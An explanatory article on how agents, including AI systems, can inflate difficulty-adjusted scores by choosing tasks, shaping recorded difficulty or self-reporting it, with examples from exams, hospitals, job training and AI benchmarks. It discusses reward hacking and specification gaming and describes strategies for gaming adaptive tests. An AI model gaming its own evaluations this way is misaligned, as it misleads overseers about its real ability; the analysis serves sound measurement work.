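# Gaming difficulty-adjusted scores when agents can choose or describe their own tasks

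## What is a difficulty-adjusted score, and how can the scored agent influence it?

A difficulty-adjusted score gives more credit for success on harder tasks. It lets an evaluator, who sets the scoring rule and wants to learn how able the agents are, compare agents that did different tasks. An agent can be a pupil, a forecaster, a hospital, a firm, an AI system or the company that built it. Such scores are common in education, health care and AI research, but an agent can often influence which tasks it does, how they are described, or what difficulty rating they receive. It can use that influence to raise its score without getting any better at the work.

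Scores don't need adjusting for difficulty when everyone answers the same questions. Benton (2021), in *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception*, points out that this is the case in most high-stakes English exams, so nobody can argue that a rival had the easier paper. A minority of exams let candidates choose their questions, which brings problems of its own. A computer adaptive test, by contrast, gives a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, so strong and weak candidates can finish with similar numbers of right answers, and the examiner learns little from counting them.

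Raw rates can even rank a worse agent above a better one. Suppose two hospitals, Ashby and Barton, each admit 1,000 patients. Ashby admits 900 for planned treatment and 100 as emergencies, while Barton admits 100 for planned treatment and 900 as emergencies. At both hospitals, 1% of planned patients die. Among emergency patients, the death rate is 6% at Ashby and 4% at Barton. Barton does better with emergencies and equally well with planned patients, yet it has 37 deaths to Ashby's 15 because it admits more emergencies. NHS England (2026) adjusts its own mortality indicator for the method of admission because crude death rates tend to be lower for planned admissions than for others.

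The mix of tasks affects how agents compare even when they all face the same ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, consider two AI models that do equally well on easy questions but differ on hard ones. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) made up mostly of easy questions will give the two nearly equal scores. In 10 of the 25 popular benchmarks they examined, the questions' difficulty would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the full range for the questions to be evenly spread.

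### Three common corrections

The tidiest correction comes from psychometrics, the science of testing people. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, puts ability and difficulty on a single scale and makes the chance of success depend only on the distance between them:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An agent whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. With ability one unit above the difficulty it succeeds 73% of the time, and with two units, 88%. The unit is the logit, the log of the odds of success, and taking the log of the odds on both sides turns the formula round:

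log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

Now suppose an agent attempts many tasks that all carry the same recorded difficulty, which is the figure the evaluator has on file, and succeeds on a share p of them. The estimate of its ability is then

ability = recorded difficulty + log(p / (1 − p))

The second term reflects how the agent did. The first is the difficulty correction, and it enters one for one.

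Someone has to supply the recorded difficulty. Exam boards try questions out on real candidates first. Sun and colleagues, for most of their benchmarks, had 12 language models attempt each question up to 32 times. The failure rate alone isn't enough, because if weak models fail one question as often as strong models fail another, the first question is easier. Statisticians therefore estimate the test-takers' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. The estimates depend on the group tested. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which uses a related method to rate AI systems, notes that all the parameters may change if the subjects or the questions do.

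Evaluators usually score hospitals by the ratio of observed to expected outcomes. For deaths, the evaluator estimates how many an average hospital would have had with the same patients, and divides the actual number by that estimate. NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) is such a ratio for deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge. If the national death rate is 1% for planned patients and 5% for emergencies, Ashby's expected deaths come to 14 and Barton's to 46. Ashby's ratio is 1.07 and Barton's is 0.80, so Barton, the better hospital, is ahead again. But in *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)*, NHS England calls the expected number a statistical construct and tells readers not to rank hospital trusts by the ratio. One good reason is that each ratio compares a hospital with the average for its own mix of patients, so the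 ratios of two hospitals are based on different mixes.

AI researchers have also begun to measure difficulty by the clock. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on most of a set of software tasks and took an average of the successful times as the length t of each task. They then fitted a curve to the results of each AI agent:

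P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here h is the agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If log h is treated as ability and log t as difficulty, this is the Rasch formula with an adjustable slope. The difficulty figures come from human working times, whereas the usual psychometric methods infer them from the test-takers' own results. An AI agent's results therefore don't affect the difficulty figure, but it still depends on which humans are timed. On a set of real code repairs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

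### Where the agent gets its leverage

If an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks that all have a recorded difficulty of 0, the evaluator rates it 0, because the log of even odds is zero. If the file instead lists the same tasks at difficulty 1, solving the same 50 earns the agent a rating of 1. To gain that extra logit with the tasks listed at 0, it would have had to solve 73.

The evaluator can't tell from the success rate which file is right, because an agent of ability 0 facing tasks of difficulty 0 produces the same results as an agent of ability 1 facing tasks of difficulty 1. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty left the fit unchanged, so they fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at zero. This works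 because many models took overlapping sets of benchmarks, which links the difficulties to one another. If only one agent attempts its tasks, there are no such links, and the evaluator can't use other agents' results to show that its difficulty figures are too high.

It helps to write the error out. Call the effective difficulty of a task how hard it really is for this particular agent. Luck aside, the log odds of the agent's success equal its true ability minus the effective difficulty. Put that into the estimate and

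rating = true ability + (recorded difficulty − effective difficulty)

If the record matches the tasks, the bracket is zero and the rating is right. Any gap between the two figures is added directly to the rating. The effect is smaller when only some of the tasks have a wrong figure. If the file had listed 50 of those 100 tasks at difficulty 1 and the rest at 0, the agent with 50 successes would have been rated 0.5.

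An agent can open the gap in three ways.

**Task selection** means influencing the score by choosing which tasks to attempt, submit or have counted. Suppose an evaluator adjusts a barrister's win rate for the type of case. She reads the files and, within each type, takes the cases she expects to win. The recorded difficulty may be accurate for burglary cases in general but too high for the ones she takes. She has a fair idea how she would have done in the cases she turned away, but the evaluator never sees those cases.

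The agent's room to influence its score this way depends on how much tasks with the same recorded difficulty differ for it, and they can differ a great deal. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research group METR, an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR chose those tasks, but an agent that could tell in advance which ones it always solved, and was free to skip the others, could show a perfect record at the same recorded difficulty. The Rasch estimate would then have no finite value.

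In **difficulty shaping**, the agent changes the appearance or documentation of its tasks so that their recorded difficulty rises, without changing which tasks it takes. A garage that has to finish each repair within a standard time, with an allowance for cars in bad condition, can write "heavy corrosion, seized bolts" on the job sheet of a car that had neither. The evaluator knows the car's condition only from the sheet. Shaping doesn't require lying. A garage that notes every real patch of rust will seem to get harder cars than a competitor that doesn't. Hospitals face the same temptation when they code diagnoses.

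With **self-reported difficulty**, the agent supplies the difficulty figure itself. Suppose a manager asks a programmer how many days a job will take and later judges her by whether she beat the estimate. She expects to need five days but says ten. Only she knows how hard she expects the job to be for her, and the manager has no other figure to compare with hers. Her estimate is harder to check than the garage's job sheet, because an inspector who gets to the car in time can look for corrosion, but nobody can inspect what she expected.

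### Three terms from neighbouring fields

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means raising a measured reward without achieving what the reward stands for. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a measured reward and a true reward as "hackable" if there are two ways of behaving, a and b, such that b earns more of the measured reward and a earns more of the true one. A difficulty-adjusted score meets this condition if, for example, a is practice that adds half a logit of ability and b is paperwork that adds a whole logit of recorded difficulty. The condition is easy to meet. Skalse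 and colleagues prove that when every possible randomised behaviour is included, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all behaviour alike. To predict whether an agent will actually switch from a to b, we also need to know the downsides of switching.

Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules whose subjects change their features in response to the rule. In the version set out in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a player called Contestant may then alter its features before Jury applies the rule. Contestant does so only when the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of the change. In the paper's example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success at school, and parents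 respond by filling the attic with books nobody will read. For a difficulty correction, the features are whatever determines the recorded difficulty, and the burden is the effort of changing them plus the risk of getting caught. The theory usually assumes that the agent sees the whole rule before it responds. This is a worst case, and *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, acknowledges that real agents seldom know so much.

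A rule is incentive-compatible if the agent's best strategy is to report honestly and to make whatever effort the rule requires. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1972. The Nobel Prize website's *Popular information* on the 2007 economics prize, which Hurwicz shared, gives an example in which Erika wants to sell a piano and Peter may want to buy it. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher they trade halfway between the two. Erika does better by asking for slightly more than the piano is worth to her, because she loses only sales that would have earned her very little and gets a better price on the rest. So the rule is not incentive-compatible, although exaggerating sometimes loses Erika a sale. An agent takes no such risk when its rating relies on the difficulty it reports, and each extra logit it reports adds a full logit to its rating.

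### Gaming and specialisation

Many agents choose their tasks for good reasons. A surgeon who is good with knees may choose knee operations, which benefits her patients, and it would be odd to call that gaming. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as using methods that, "while not dishonest or against the rules", give someone an unintended advantage. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses a causal test instead. An agent's response to a rule is improvement if it changes the quality the evaluator cares about, and gaming if it changes only the prediction of that quality. Podimata's examples fit this test well, since a student who studies more improves, while a student who moves to a weaker school to get a higher class rank is gaming.

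Whether the knee surgeon passes the test for improvement depends on which quality is being measured. She fails if it is general surgical skill, because choosing knees hasn't made her a better surgeon, but she passes if it is how well patients do. It may be fairest to ask whether she would make the same choice if nobody kept score, though an evaluator will rarely be able to find out. Miller and colleagues show that designing a rule that reliably rewards improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the outcome and which are only correlated with it.

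Her rating shifts whatever her motives. Knee operations are easier for her than for the average surgeon, so their recorded difficulty exceeds their effective difficulty and the bracket in the formula is positive. The two imaginary hospitals show the same effect. Barton has a ratio of 0.80, without any gaming, because it treats many emergencies and handles them well. If it had Ashby's patients, with the same doctors and the same death rate for each kind of patient, its ratio would be 13 deaths over 14 expected, or 0.93.

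AI models specialise too. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than expected from their overall capability on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, while several of them scored lower than expected on GeoBench, which tests work with images as well as text. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The researchers call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. If the companies do, a rating based only on coding tasks would overstate Claude's general ability, even if nobody at Anthropic tried to influence the choice of tasks.

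How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The surgeon's high rating is the right one to use when deciding who should operate on knees. As a measure of general skill it is too high, by the same arithmetic as if she had padded her patients' records. An evaluator who sees only the rating can't tell whether she specialized or padded the records. A penalty for agents who pick their own tasks therefore also penalizes honest specialists, and a ban on picking gives up the benefit of having good knee surgeons operate on knees.

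## What goes wrong when agents choose which tasks count?

A difficulty correction removes the reward for picking tasks that everybody finds easy. But the recorded difficulty is an average over many agents, so an agent that knows its own strengths can still raise its score by picking tasks that are easier for it than for the others.

### A private advantage

An agent of ability 0 might face a bank of 1,000 tasks, all with a recorded difficulty of 2. On 100 of the tasks, the agent has a private advantage of 1.5 logits, perhaps because it has done similar work before. On each of the other 900, it has a disadvantage of a sixth of a logit. The advantages and disadvantages cancel out over the whole bank, so the recorded difficulty is right for this agent on average.

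If the evaluator draws tasks at random, the agent solves about 13% of them and its rating comes to 0.1, which is close to the truth. (With no strengths or weaknesses it would solve 12%.) If the agent can choose, it takes the 100 tasks that suit it. Their effective difficulty is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so its chance of success on each is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)) = 0.38

and the evaluator's estimate of its ability is

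rating = 2 + log(0.38 / 0.62) = 1.5

The agent solves 38% of its tasks instead of 12%, and its rating rises by its full private advantage. This happens at any level of difficulty. If all the tasks had a recorded and average difficulty of −1, the agent would solve 92% of its favourites and again get a rating of 1.5.

The evaluator can't fix this by measuring the average more carefully. Trying the tasks out on ten times as many agents would give a more precise figure for the typical agent, but this agent would still beat it by 1.5 logits on its favourite tasks. Separate figures for each type of task would help if the agent's strengths followed the evaluator's types, but some variation usually remains within each type, as with the barrister who picks her burglary cases.

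The evaluator doesn't have results for the other 900 tasks. The agent skipped them because it expected to do badly, and it would have solved about 10% of them. This selection is non-ignorable, meaning it depends on how the agent would have done on the tasks it skipped. Leaving tasks out isn't a problem if a coin toss decides which ones to drop, or if a computer adaptive test picks each question based on answers already recorded. *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, by Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn, uses the term internal selection for the adaptive case.

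An evaluator who assumes nothing about the missing results can only place the agent's rating between −1.2 and 4.7. The agent succeeded on 38 of the 100 tasks it chose, so it could have succeeded on anywhere from 38 to 938 of the full 1,000.

Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, worked out when an evaluator may apply the Rasch model and its relatives to chosen questions as if nobody had chosen them. Except in extraordinary circumstances, two conditions must hold. After accounting for the recorded answers, people's choices must be unrelated to the answers they would have given to the skipped questions, and to their ability. Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018), in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*, put this more plainly. Candidates must be unable to tell which questions they would get right,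 and strong candidates must not lean towards easier or harder questions than weak ones do. Any agent that knows its own strengths violates the first condition.

Choice can also bias the difficulty estimates if the evaluator calculates them from the answers of people who chose their questions. Bradlow and Thomas simulated 5,000 candidates who answered 50 compulsory questions and one question from each of 75 pairs. When the choice within a pair depended on how the candidate would have answered, the standard method made every group of questions look too easy, especially the optional ones. This bias can lower the ratings of agents that don't choose their tasks, rather than raise the ratings of those that do. Suppose that every other agent takes only tasks on which it has an advantage of 1.5 logits. The estimated difficulty of those tasks then falls from 2 to 0.5, and an agent of ability 0 that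 chooses as well as the others gets its correct rating of 0. An agent of the same ability that doesn't choose still solves 12% of its tasks, but its rating drops to −1.5.

### Students who chose and then had to answer everything

Researchers can find out how people would have done on the tasks they skipped by asking them to choose and then having them complete all the tasks. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) did this with multiple-choice chemistry questions in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*. According to the abstract under Wang's name, the 213 participants were high school students who had taken the Advanced Placement Chemistry exam, an American test of college-level work. Equating means adjusting scores on different versions of an exam for their difficulty. When students choose their questions, each combination of choices is in effect a different version.

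Pena and colleagues, who report 225 students, describe one pair of questions. Question 12 was much harder than question 11, and only 20% of the students said they would rather answer it. Those students did far better on question 11 than on question 12, so following their preference would have lowered their marks. The students who preferred question 11 outperformed them on both questions.

An examiner who saw only the chosen answers would overestimate how much harder question 12 was than question 11 and give too much credit for it. The students who answered question 12 would be weaker on average, so the gap between the two success rates would reflect the students as well as the questions. The comparison fails because the choice is related to ability, even though the students made a mistake in choosing the harder question and were not gaming the score.

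Thissen and colleagues concluded that a test that offers choice is fair only when the choice is unnecessary. To adjust the scores properly, the examiner has to know how students would have answered the questions they skipped. If each student finds all the questions equally hard, the examiner can safely assume they would have done just as well on the skipped ones, but then students gain nothing by choosing. If some students do gain, the examiner needs their answers to the skipped questions too, so those students have to take the whole exam.

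That conclusion is stricter than some purposes require. Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, allow that an exam board can offer a choice of questions if it does extra work, including collecting answers from well-motivated people who did not choose their questions. They also accept choice when the reasons for it are irrelevant to the skill being tested. A handwriting test, for example, could let pupils copy any poem they like. But Wainer and Thissen see no way of equating portfolios, in which candidates submit a selection of their own work, because there can be as many versions of the test as there are candidates.

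Essays give a better idea of how well people choose. Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996), in *Choice Among Essay Topics*, compared history students' scores on the topic they preferred with their scores on another topic. On average, students scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on their preferred topic, in both American and European history. But 32% of the students in American history and 29% in European history scored higher on the other topic. Bridgeman and colleagues call these wrong choices, which may be too harsh. Essay marks vary with the marker and the day, so some of these students probably chose sensibly and were unlucky.

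Even so, the choosers were far from perfect, and their scores still went up. An agent that could try tasks in private before deciding which to submit would make fewer mistakes and would probably gain more.

In the same study, the essay students preferred was, if anything, a slightly better guide to who was good at history. In American history, scores on the preferred essay correlated 0.40 with an outside measure of proficiency, against 0.34 for the other essay. In European history the figures were 0.52 and 0.44. One plausible reason is that no history course covers everything, so an essay on an assigned topic partly measures whether the teacher got to it. An evaluator who only wants to rank students might therefore do well to let them choose, but that doesn't help with fairness between students who chose different topics. Linn, Betebenner and Wheeler (1998), in *Problem choice by test takers*,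 examined a state test in Oregon that let students do either of two longer problems, and found that scores differed according to the problem chosen. They thought the choice might be justified, but wanted some adjustment for it before anyone used the scores for high-stakes decisions.

Later researchers have used this design, now called "choose one, answer all", to measure the effect of choice across a whole test. Liu and Wang, in *An empirical analysis of choice effects in examinee-selected items*, gave 513 students, aged about 14, a mathematics test with two compulsory questions and seven pairs. For each pair, the students said which question they preferred and why, then answered both. Students with more mathematical ability tended to benefit more from choosing. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Item response models for examinee-selected items*, found the same tendency in a college entrance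 exam, where abler candidates generally made better choices. If this holds widely, free choice widens the gap between strong and weak candidates, because strong candidates get credit for choosing well as well as for their ability.

### Can a model subtract the effect of choice?

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of credit. They gave each person a second number, the choice effect, which stands for how much that person gains by choosing. In its Rasch form the model is

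log(P / (1 − P)) = ability + choice effect − difficulty

For the agent with the private advantage, the right-hand side is 0 + 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which gives the 38% success rate. An evaluator who can estimate the choice effect can leave it out and report an ability of 0.

However, an agent with an ability of 1.5 and no choice effect also gives 1.5 + 0 − 2 = −0.5. The two agents therefore have the same success rate on the chosen tasks, and more chosen tasks would only give a more exact estimate of the sum of ability and choice effect. The abler agent would also have solved 38% of the tasks it skipped, while the agent that picks its favourites would have solved about 10%.

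Compulsory questions make it possible to separate a person's ability from their gain from choosing, because choice doesn't affect which compulsory questions they answer. But the evaluator has to assume that compulsory and optional questions test the same ability, and that one number can describe a person's gain from choosing across all the optional questions. The second assumption fails for a candidate who chooses well in algebra and badly in geometry. The model also needs an assumption about how ability and gain from choosing vary together in the population. Wang and colleagues use a bivariate normal distribution, in which each follows a bell curve and a single correlation describes the link between them.

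In simulations, Wang and colleagues' model recovered the true values accurately, and the extra number did almost no harm when people's choices had no effect. The model also fitted the data better than a standard one when the simulated people chose in a way it didn't allow for. That is somewhat reassuring, but a better fit to the recorded answers isn't evidence about the unrecorded ones. Pena and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues say their model doesn't give valid results when choices break Bradlow and Thomas's conditions.

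Liu and Wang (2017), in *Non-ignorable missingness item response theory models for choice effects in examinee-selected items*, use people's choices of questions as data. One part of their model describes the answers, and another describes how a hidden trait affects which combination of questions each person picks. If people with a high value of that trait also tend to have high ability, the evaluator can use someone's choices to correct the estimate of their ability. Here too, the model assumes that the trait and ability follow a bivariate normal distribution. It also assumes that, among people with the same value of the trait, choices are unrelated to how they would have answered. This assumption fails if someone picks a question because they recognise it from last week's homework.

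The method also needs an impractical amount of data when candidates have many questions to choose from. It needs two parameters for every possible combination of questions, and Liu and Wang recommend at least ten people per parameter. Pena and colleagues calculated the requirement for a test in which candidates choose 20 of 50 questions. There are about 47 trillion combinations, so the test would need more than 900 trillion candidates.

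Pena and colleagues get round this by counting how often candidates choose each pair of questions together. If candidates favour questions they expect to get right, the questions that many of them choose together are probably easy, which gives the evaluator a hint about difficulty that doesn't depend on the answers. The researchers tested this on 1,000 simulated candidates who each chose 20 of 50 questions. In one version, candidates favoured questions below their ability level. In another, they favoured questions they would have answered correctly, as if they had seen the results beforehand.

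The standard Rasch model failed badly when candidates were ten times as likely to pick a question they would get right, as if they had seen the results. For each question, the model gave a range that should have contained the true difficulty 95% of the time. In the data set that Pena and colleagues display, the estimates were so low that none of the 50 ranges did. Their own model reduced the scatter of the errors, but its estimates were still generally too low. To remove this bias, they needed either two questions that everyone had to answer or a few questions of known difficulty.

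They add that in a real exam there is no way to tell which of the two kinds of choosing took place. This is the main weakness of all such models, because their key assumption is about how people would have answered the questions they skipped, and the data don't include those answers. The two compulsory questions are an easy but limited fix, because they shift all the difficulty figures by the same amount. A candidate who chooses much more shrewdly than the others still has an advantage.

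Liu and Wang could check their models against complete data because their 513 students had answered every question. They hid the answers to the questions the students had not preferred, fitted the models to the rest, and compared the results with those from the full set. The models with a choice effect came closer to the full results than the traditional models did. This is good evidence for using such a model with similar students and questions, at least when the students have no particular reason to choose strategically. It is much weaker evidence about an agent whose income depends on the score, since it may choose in ways the students did not.

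Culpepper and Balamuta (2015), in *A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests*, avoid missing answers with an "answer two, choose one" design. People answer both questions and then choose between them, under a payment scheme meant to encourage good choices. People tended to choose in line with their ability, and their choices were about as informative as their answers. Because people must do every task, the method is of little use when choice is meant to save work.

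### When the choice itself is a sign of skill

Forecasters often choose their questions. A site or tournament may list hundreds, on topics such as elections, wars or oil prices, and each person answers the ones that appeal to them. Forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened. A forecaster who sticks to near-certainties will get a good Brier score without much skill. In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues adapted psychometric models to forecasting to account for the difficulty of the questions. Other systems compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. This adjusts for questions that are hard for everyone, but doesn't correct for a forecaster's private advantage on particular questions.

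In a follow-up paper, *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (2017), Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues asked whether good and bad forecasters select questions differently, and whether an evaluator could use that difference. They extended their psychometric model to include which questions each person had answered as well as the forecasts. Good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, and people's selections added information about their skill beyond what the forecasts provided.

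By Bradlow and Thomas's standard this is a fault in the data, because choices depend on ability. Merkle and colleagues use that dependence as evidence. In *Choosing*, Thissen and Wainer (1992) had gone further with exams, arguing that a list of the questions a candidate chose, without any marking of the answers, may measure proficiency as reliably as a traditionally graded test. The list can separate strong candidates from weak ones if only the strong ones recognise the good questions.

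People who know about either finding can exploit it. A weak candidate who learns which questions strong candidates choose can choose the same ones, and a weak forecaster can answer more questions. Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model could give forecasters a new incentive to take part. It might, but the more the rating rewards answering many questions, the less the number of answers will indicate skill. They also found that good forecasters answered more questions, not that they picked questions that suited them. Someone who answers 300 questions has less room for cherry-picking than someone who answers 20, so the people with the best records in their data may have been among the least selective.

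### Job training and the easiest applicants

A large American training programme adjusted its performance targets for difficulty, but its staff could influence whose results counted. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, or JTPA, local centres provided classroom courses, job search help and subsidised jobs to about a million people a year, until a new programme replaced it in 1998. Centres earned money based on how many trainees had jobs at the end and what those jobs paid, an arrangement that Heckman, Smith and Taber examined in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (1996). The federal scheme used regression to set lower targets for centres whose trainees had characteristics associated with poor job prospects. Critics said the payments would lead staff to take the applicants who were easiest to place, a practice known as cream skimming. Health insurers have a similar incentive to attract patients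 who cost less than their records predict.

A regression can adjust only for what is recorded on an applicant's form. A caseworker who has interviewed two applicants with identical forms may have a good idea which of them will find a job. Such differences could easily arise under the programme's rules. Heckman and Smith (2011) point out in *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?* that the income test covered only the six months before application, so a skilled and normally well-paid worker could qualify after a few months without a job.

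Only people who had formally enrolled counted towards the standards. Staff could therefore accept an applicant, use the time before a course began to learn how employable the person was, and then decide whether to enrol them.

Earlier researchers often compared people in the programme with everyone eligible for it, and attributed the differences to cream skimming. Heckman and Smith split the route into the programme into stages: being eligible, hearing about the programme, applying and being accepted, and enrolling. Caseworkers had no control over who was eligible and little over who had heard of the programme, yet these two stages accounted for much of the difference between the groups. Critics had therefore blamed staff for some differences they didn't cause. At enrolment, where staff had the most control, Heckman and Smith did find patterns consistent with cream skimming.

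They call this evidence suggestive, and it can't be much stronger than that, because people with good job prospects might enrol more often if they are more motivated or expect to get more out of the training. Even if these people enrolled less often, staff could still be favouring them, since other influences could hide the effect. It is also hard to say exactly which incentives the staff faced. Courty and Marschke warn that several studies of the programme relied on the federal guidelines, which give an incomplete and possibly misleading account of the incentives the states actually set.

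Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found clearer evidence that centres reacted to the standards, but also found that cream skimming made little difference to the programme's efficiency. In a later chapter, they say that it may even have helped slightly. This is probably because, as they also found, trainees' jobs and wages soon after the programme did not predict how much the training helped them in the long run, and the relationship was sometimes negative. If so, a centre that picked people who would soon find work was not picking those who would benefit most or least from training. It could improve its score against the other centres while the overall value of the training stayed about the same.

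## When does a difficulty model withstand attempts to steer towards easier tasks?

The job centres could exploit facts about applicants that their caseworkers knew but the regression omitted. An agent that can only steer towards tasks that everybody finds easy gains much less, because the difficulty correction offsets its higher success rate.

This protection holds only if the recorded difficulties are accurate, the agent has no private advantage on the tasks it gets, and enough of the tasks are informative, neither so easy that the agent nearly always succeeds nor so hard that it nearly always fails. A good computer adaptive test comes close to meeting all three conditions, and psychologists have repeatedly tested ways to cheat such tests.

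### How an adaptive test arrives at a rating

*Practical Issues in Developing and Maintaining a Computerized Adaptive Testing Program* (Wise and Kingsbury, 2000) describes the two steps that an adaptive test repeats. The computer gives a question whose difficulty matches its current estimate of the person's ability, then uses the answer to update the estimate. The test ends after a set number of questions or when the estimate is precise enough.

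*Computer-Adaptive Testing* (Linacre, 2000) describes a child whose ability is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The child answers questions of difficulty 30 and 40 correctly but misses one of difficulty 50, so the computer next gives a question of difficulty 45. The child then succeeds at 45, 48 and 52, fails at 54 and 51, and succeeds at 49.

To rate such a record, Linacre gives a simple method due to Benjamin Wright, which puts the average difficulty of the questions into the usual Rasch estimate and adds a standard error:

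rating = average difficulty + log(right answers / wrong answers)

standard error = √(questions / (right answers × wrong answers))

The child has answered six questions correctly and three incorrectly, and the questions' average difficulty is 46.6. If ten points equal one logit, as is typical, the log of 6/3 adds 7 points and the rating is about 53. The standard error is also 7 points, so the estimate is still rough. After 30 questions with half of them right, the standard error would fall to less than 4 points.

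Since nearly everyone gets about half the questions right on an adaptive test, the ratings depend heavily on the difficulty figures in the question bank. Linacre is not very worried about a few bad figures, because the computer soon gives the candidate another chance at the same level. Wise and Kingsbury are more worried, because these tests tend to be short and one odd question can affect the rating a lot. Difficulties also change over time. Linacre's example is "count backwards from ten to zero", which was hard for children until they had watched rocket launches.

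In an adaptive test, candidates can influence the difficulty of the next question but can't choose its topic, so they gain little from questions that are easier for them than for others, unless questions leak. Wise and Kingsbury point out that a group can easily undermine a test with a small question bank if each member memorises a few questions and passes them on. Many adaptive tests therefore have banks of more than 1,000 questions.

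### Failing on purpose

Deliberate mistakes lead to easier questions, but they also remain recorded as wrong answers. In 1993 the psychometrician Howard Wainer pointed out a way around this on tests that let people change earlier answers. A candidate could answer everything wrong to get easy questions, then correct all the answers at the end.

Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, worked out what would happen if candidates on a 30-question test with unlimited review deliberately answered wrong to get easier questions, then went back and corrected their answers. Able candidates always lose, because even a perfect score on such easy questions doesn't earn them a high rating. Weaker candidates gain 0.2 logits at best, and a single mistake usually leaves them rated below their real ability. Anyone who leaves the test without making the corrections could lose 8 logits or more.

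A perfect score on easy questions is weak evidence of ability because people of very different ability can get one. Suppose a test has 30 questions, all with a difficulty of −4. A candidate of ability 0 has a 58% chance of answering them all correctly, and a candidate of ability 3 has a 97% chance. The second candidate is less than twice as likely to get a perfect score, so the score hardly helps the evaluator tell them apart.

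A perfect score also has no finite Rasch estimate. Wright (1988), in *Practical adaptive testing*, gets a finite standard error by counting half of one correct answer as wrong. If the evaluator adjusts the rating in the same way, a perfect score on these questions gives a rating of −4 + log(29.5/0.5), or about 0.1. The candidate of ability 0 then gains about 0.1 logits with a perfect score but is rated −0.6 after one wrong answer, while the candidate of ability 3 loses almost three logits even with a perfect score.

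With a worse rule for perfect scores, Wainer's strategy can raise candidates' ratings. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated 10,000 candidates taking a 30-question test, on a scale where the standard deviation of ability is 1. They gave every perfect score a rating of 3.5, however easy the questions, which would put a candidate in roughly the top one in 4,000. With unlimited review, candidates who used Wainer's strategy gained 0.13 on average, though there were large individual changes in both directions. Able candidates tended to gain and weak ones to lose, whereas Gershon and Bergstrom had found that able candidates lose. The most likely reason for the difference is the treatment of perfect scores. Cui and colleagues also found that candidates who guessed at random on the first pass gained slightly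 more, at 0.21. Guessing also takes less time than working out the right answer in order to avoid it.

The strategy also made the ratings far less accurate, raising the typical error from 0.22 to 0.87. Larger errors can help a candidate who expects to fail narrowly. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the true value, a candidate half a unit below the pass mark passes about 1% of the time with the smaller error and 28% with the larger one. So a strategy with no average gain may still be worth trying if the candidate only needs to pass.

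In *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates*, Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999) tried Wainer's strategy on real and simulated examinees. It raised some ability estimates and lowered others, depending on factors including the estimation method, the examinee's true ability, and how well they carried out the strategy.

Most adaptive tests have forbidden review, but candidates dislike that, and honest review does little harm. In *The Effect of Review on Student Ability and Test Efficiency*, Lunz, Bergstrom and Wright let 220 students change their answers at the end, and the ratings before and after review correlated 0.98. A good compromise is to allow review only within short blocks of questions. When Cui and colleagues divided their test into six blocks of five, Wainer's strategy gave no average gain, and the typical error was 0.23, almost the same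 as without review. With only two blocks, the typical error was 0.36. *Limiting Answer Review and Change on Computerized Adaptive Vocabulary Tests* (Vispoel, Hendrickson and Bleiler, 2000) tested blocks of five and ten questions with real candidates, and nearly all of them felt they had enough opportunity to review.

### Reading the computer's choices and stopping early

G. Gage Kingsbury described a subtler strategy in 1996. If the next question seems easier than the last one, the last answer was probably wrong, so the candidate goes back and changes it. This also works within blocks, except on the last question of each block.

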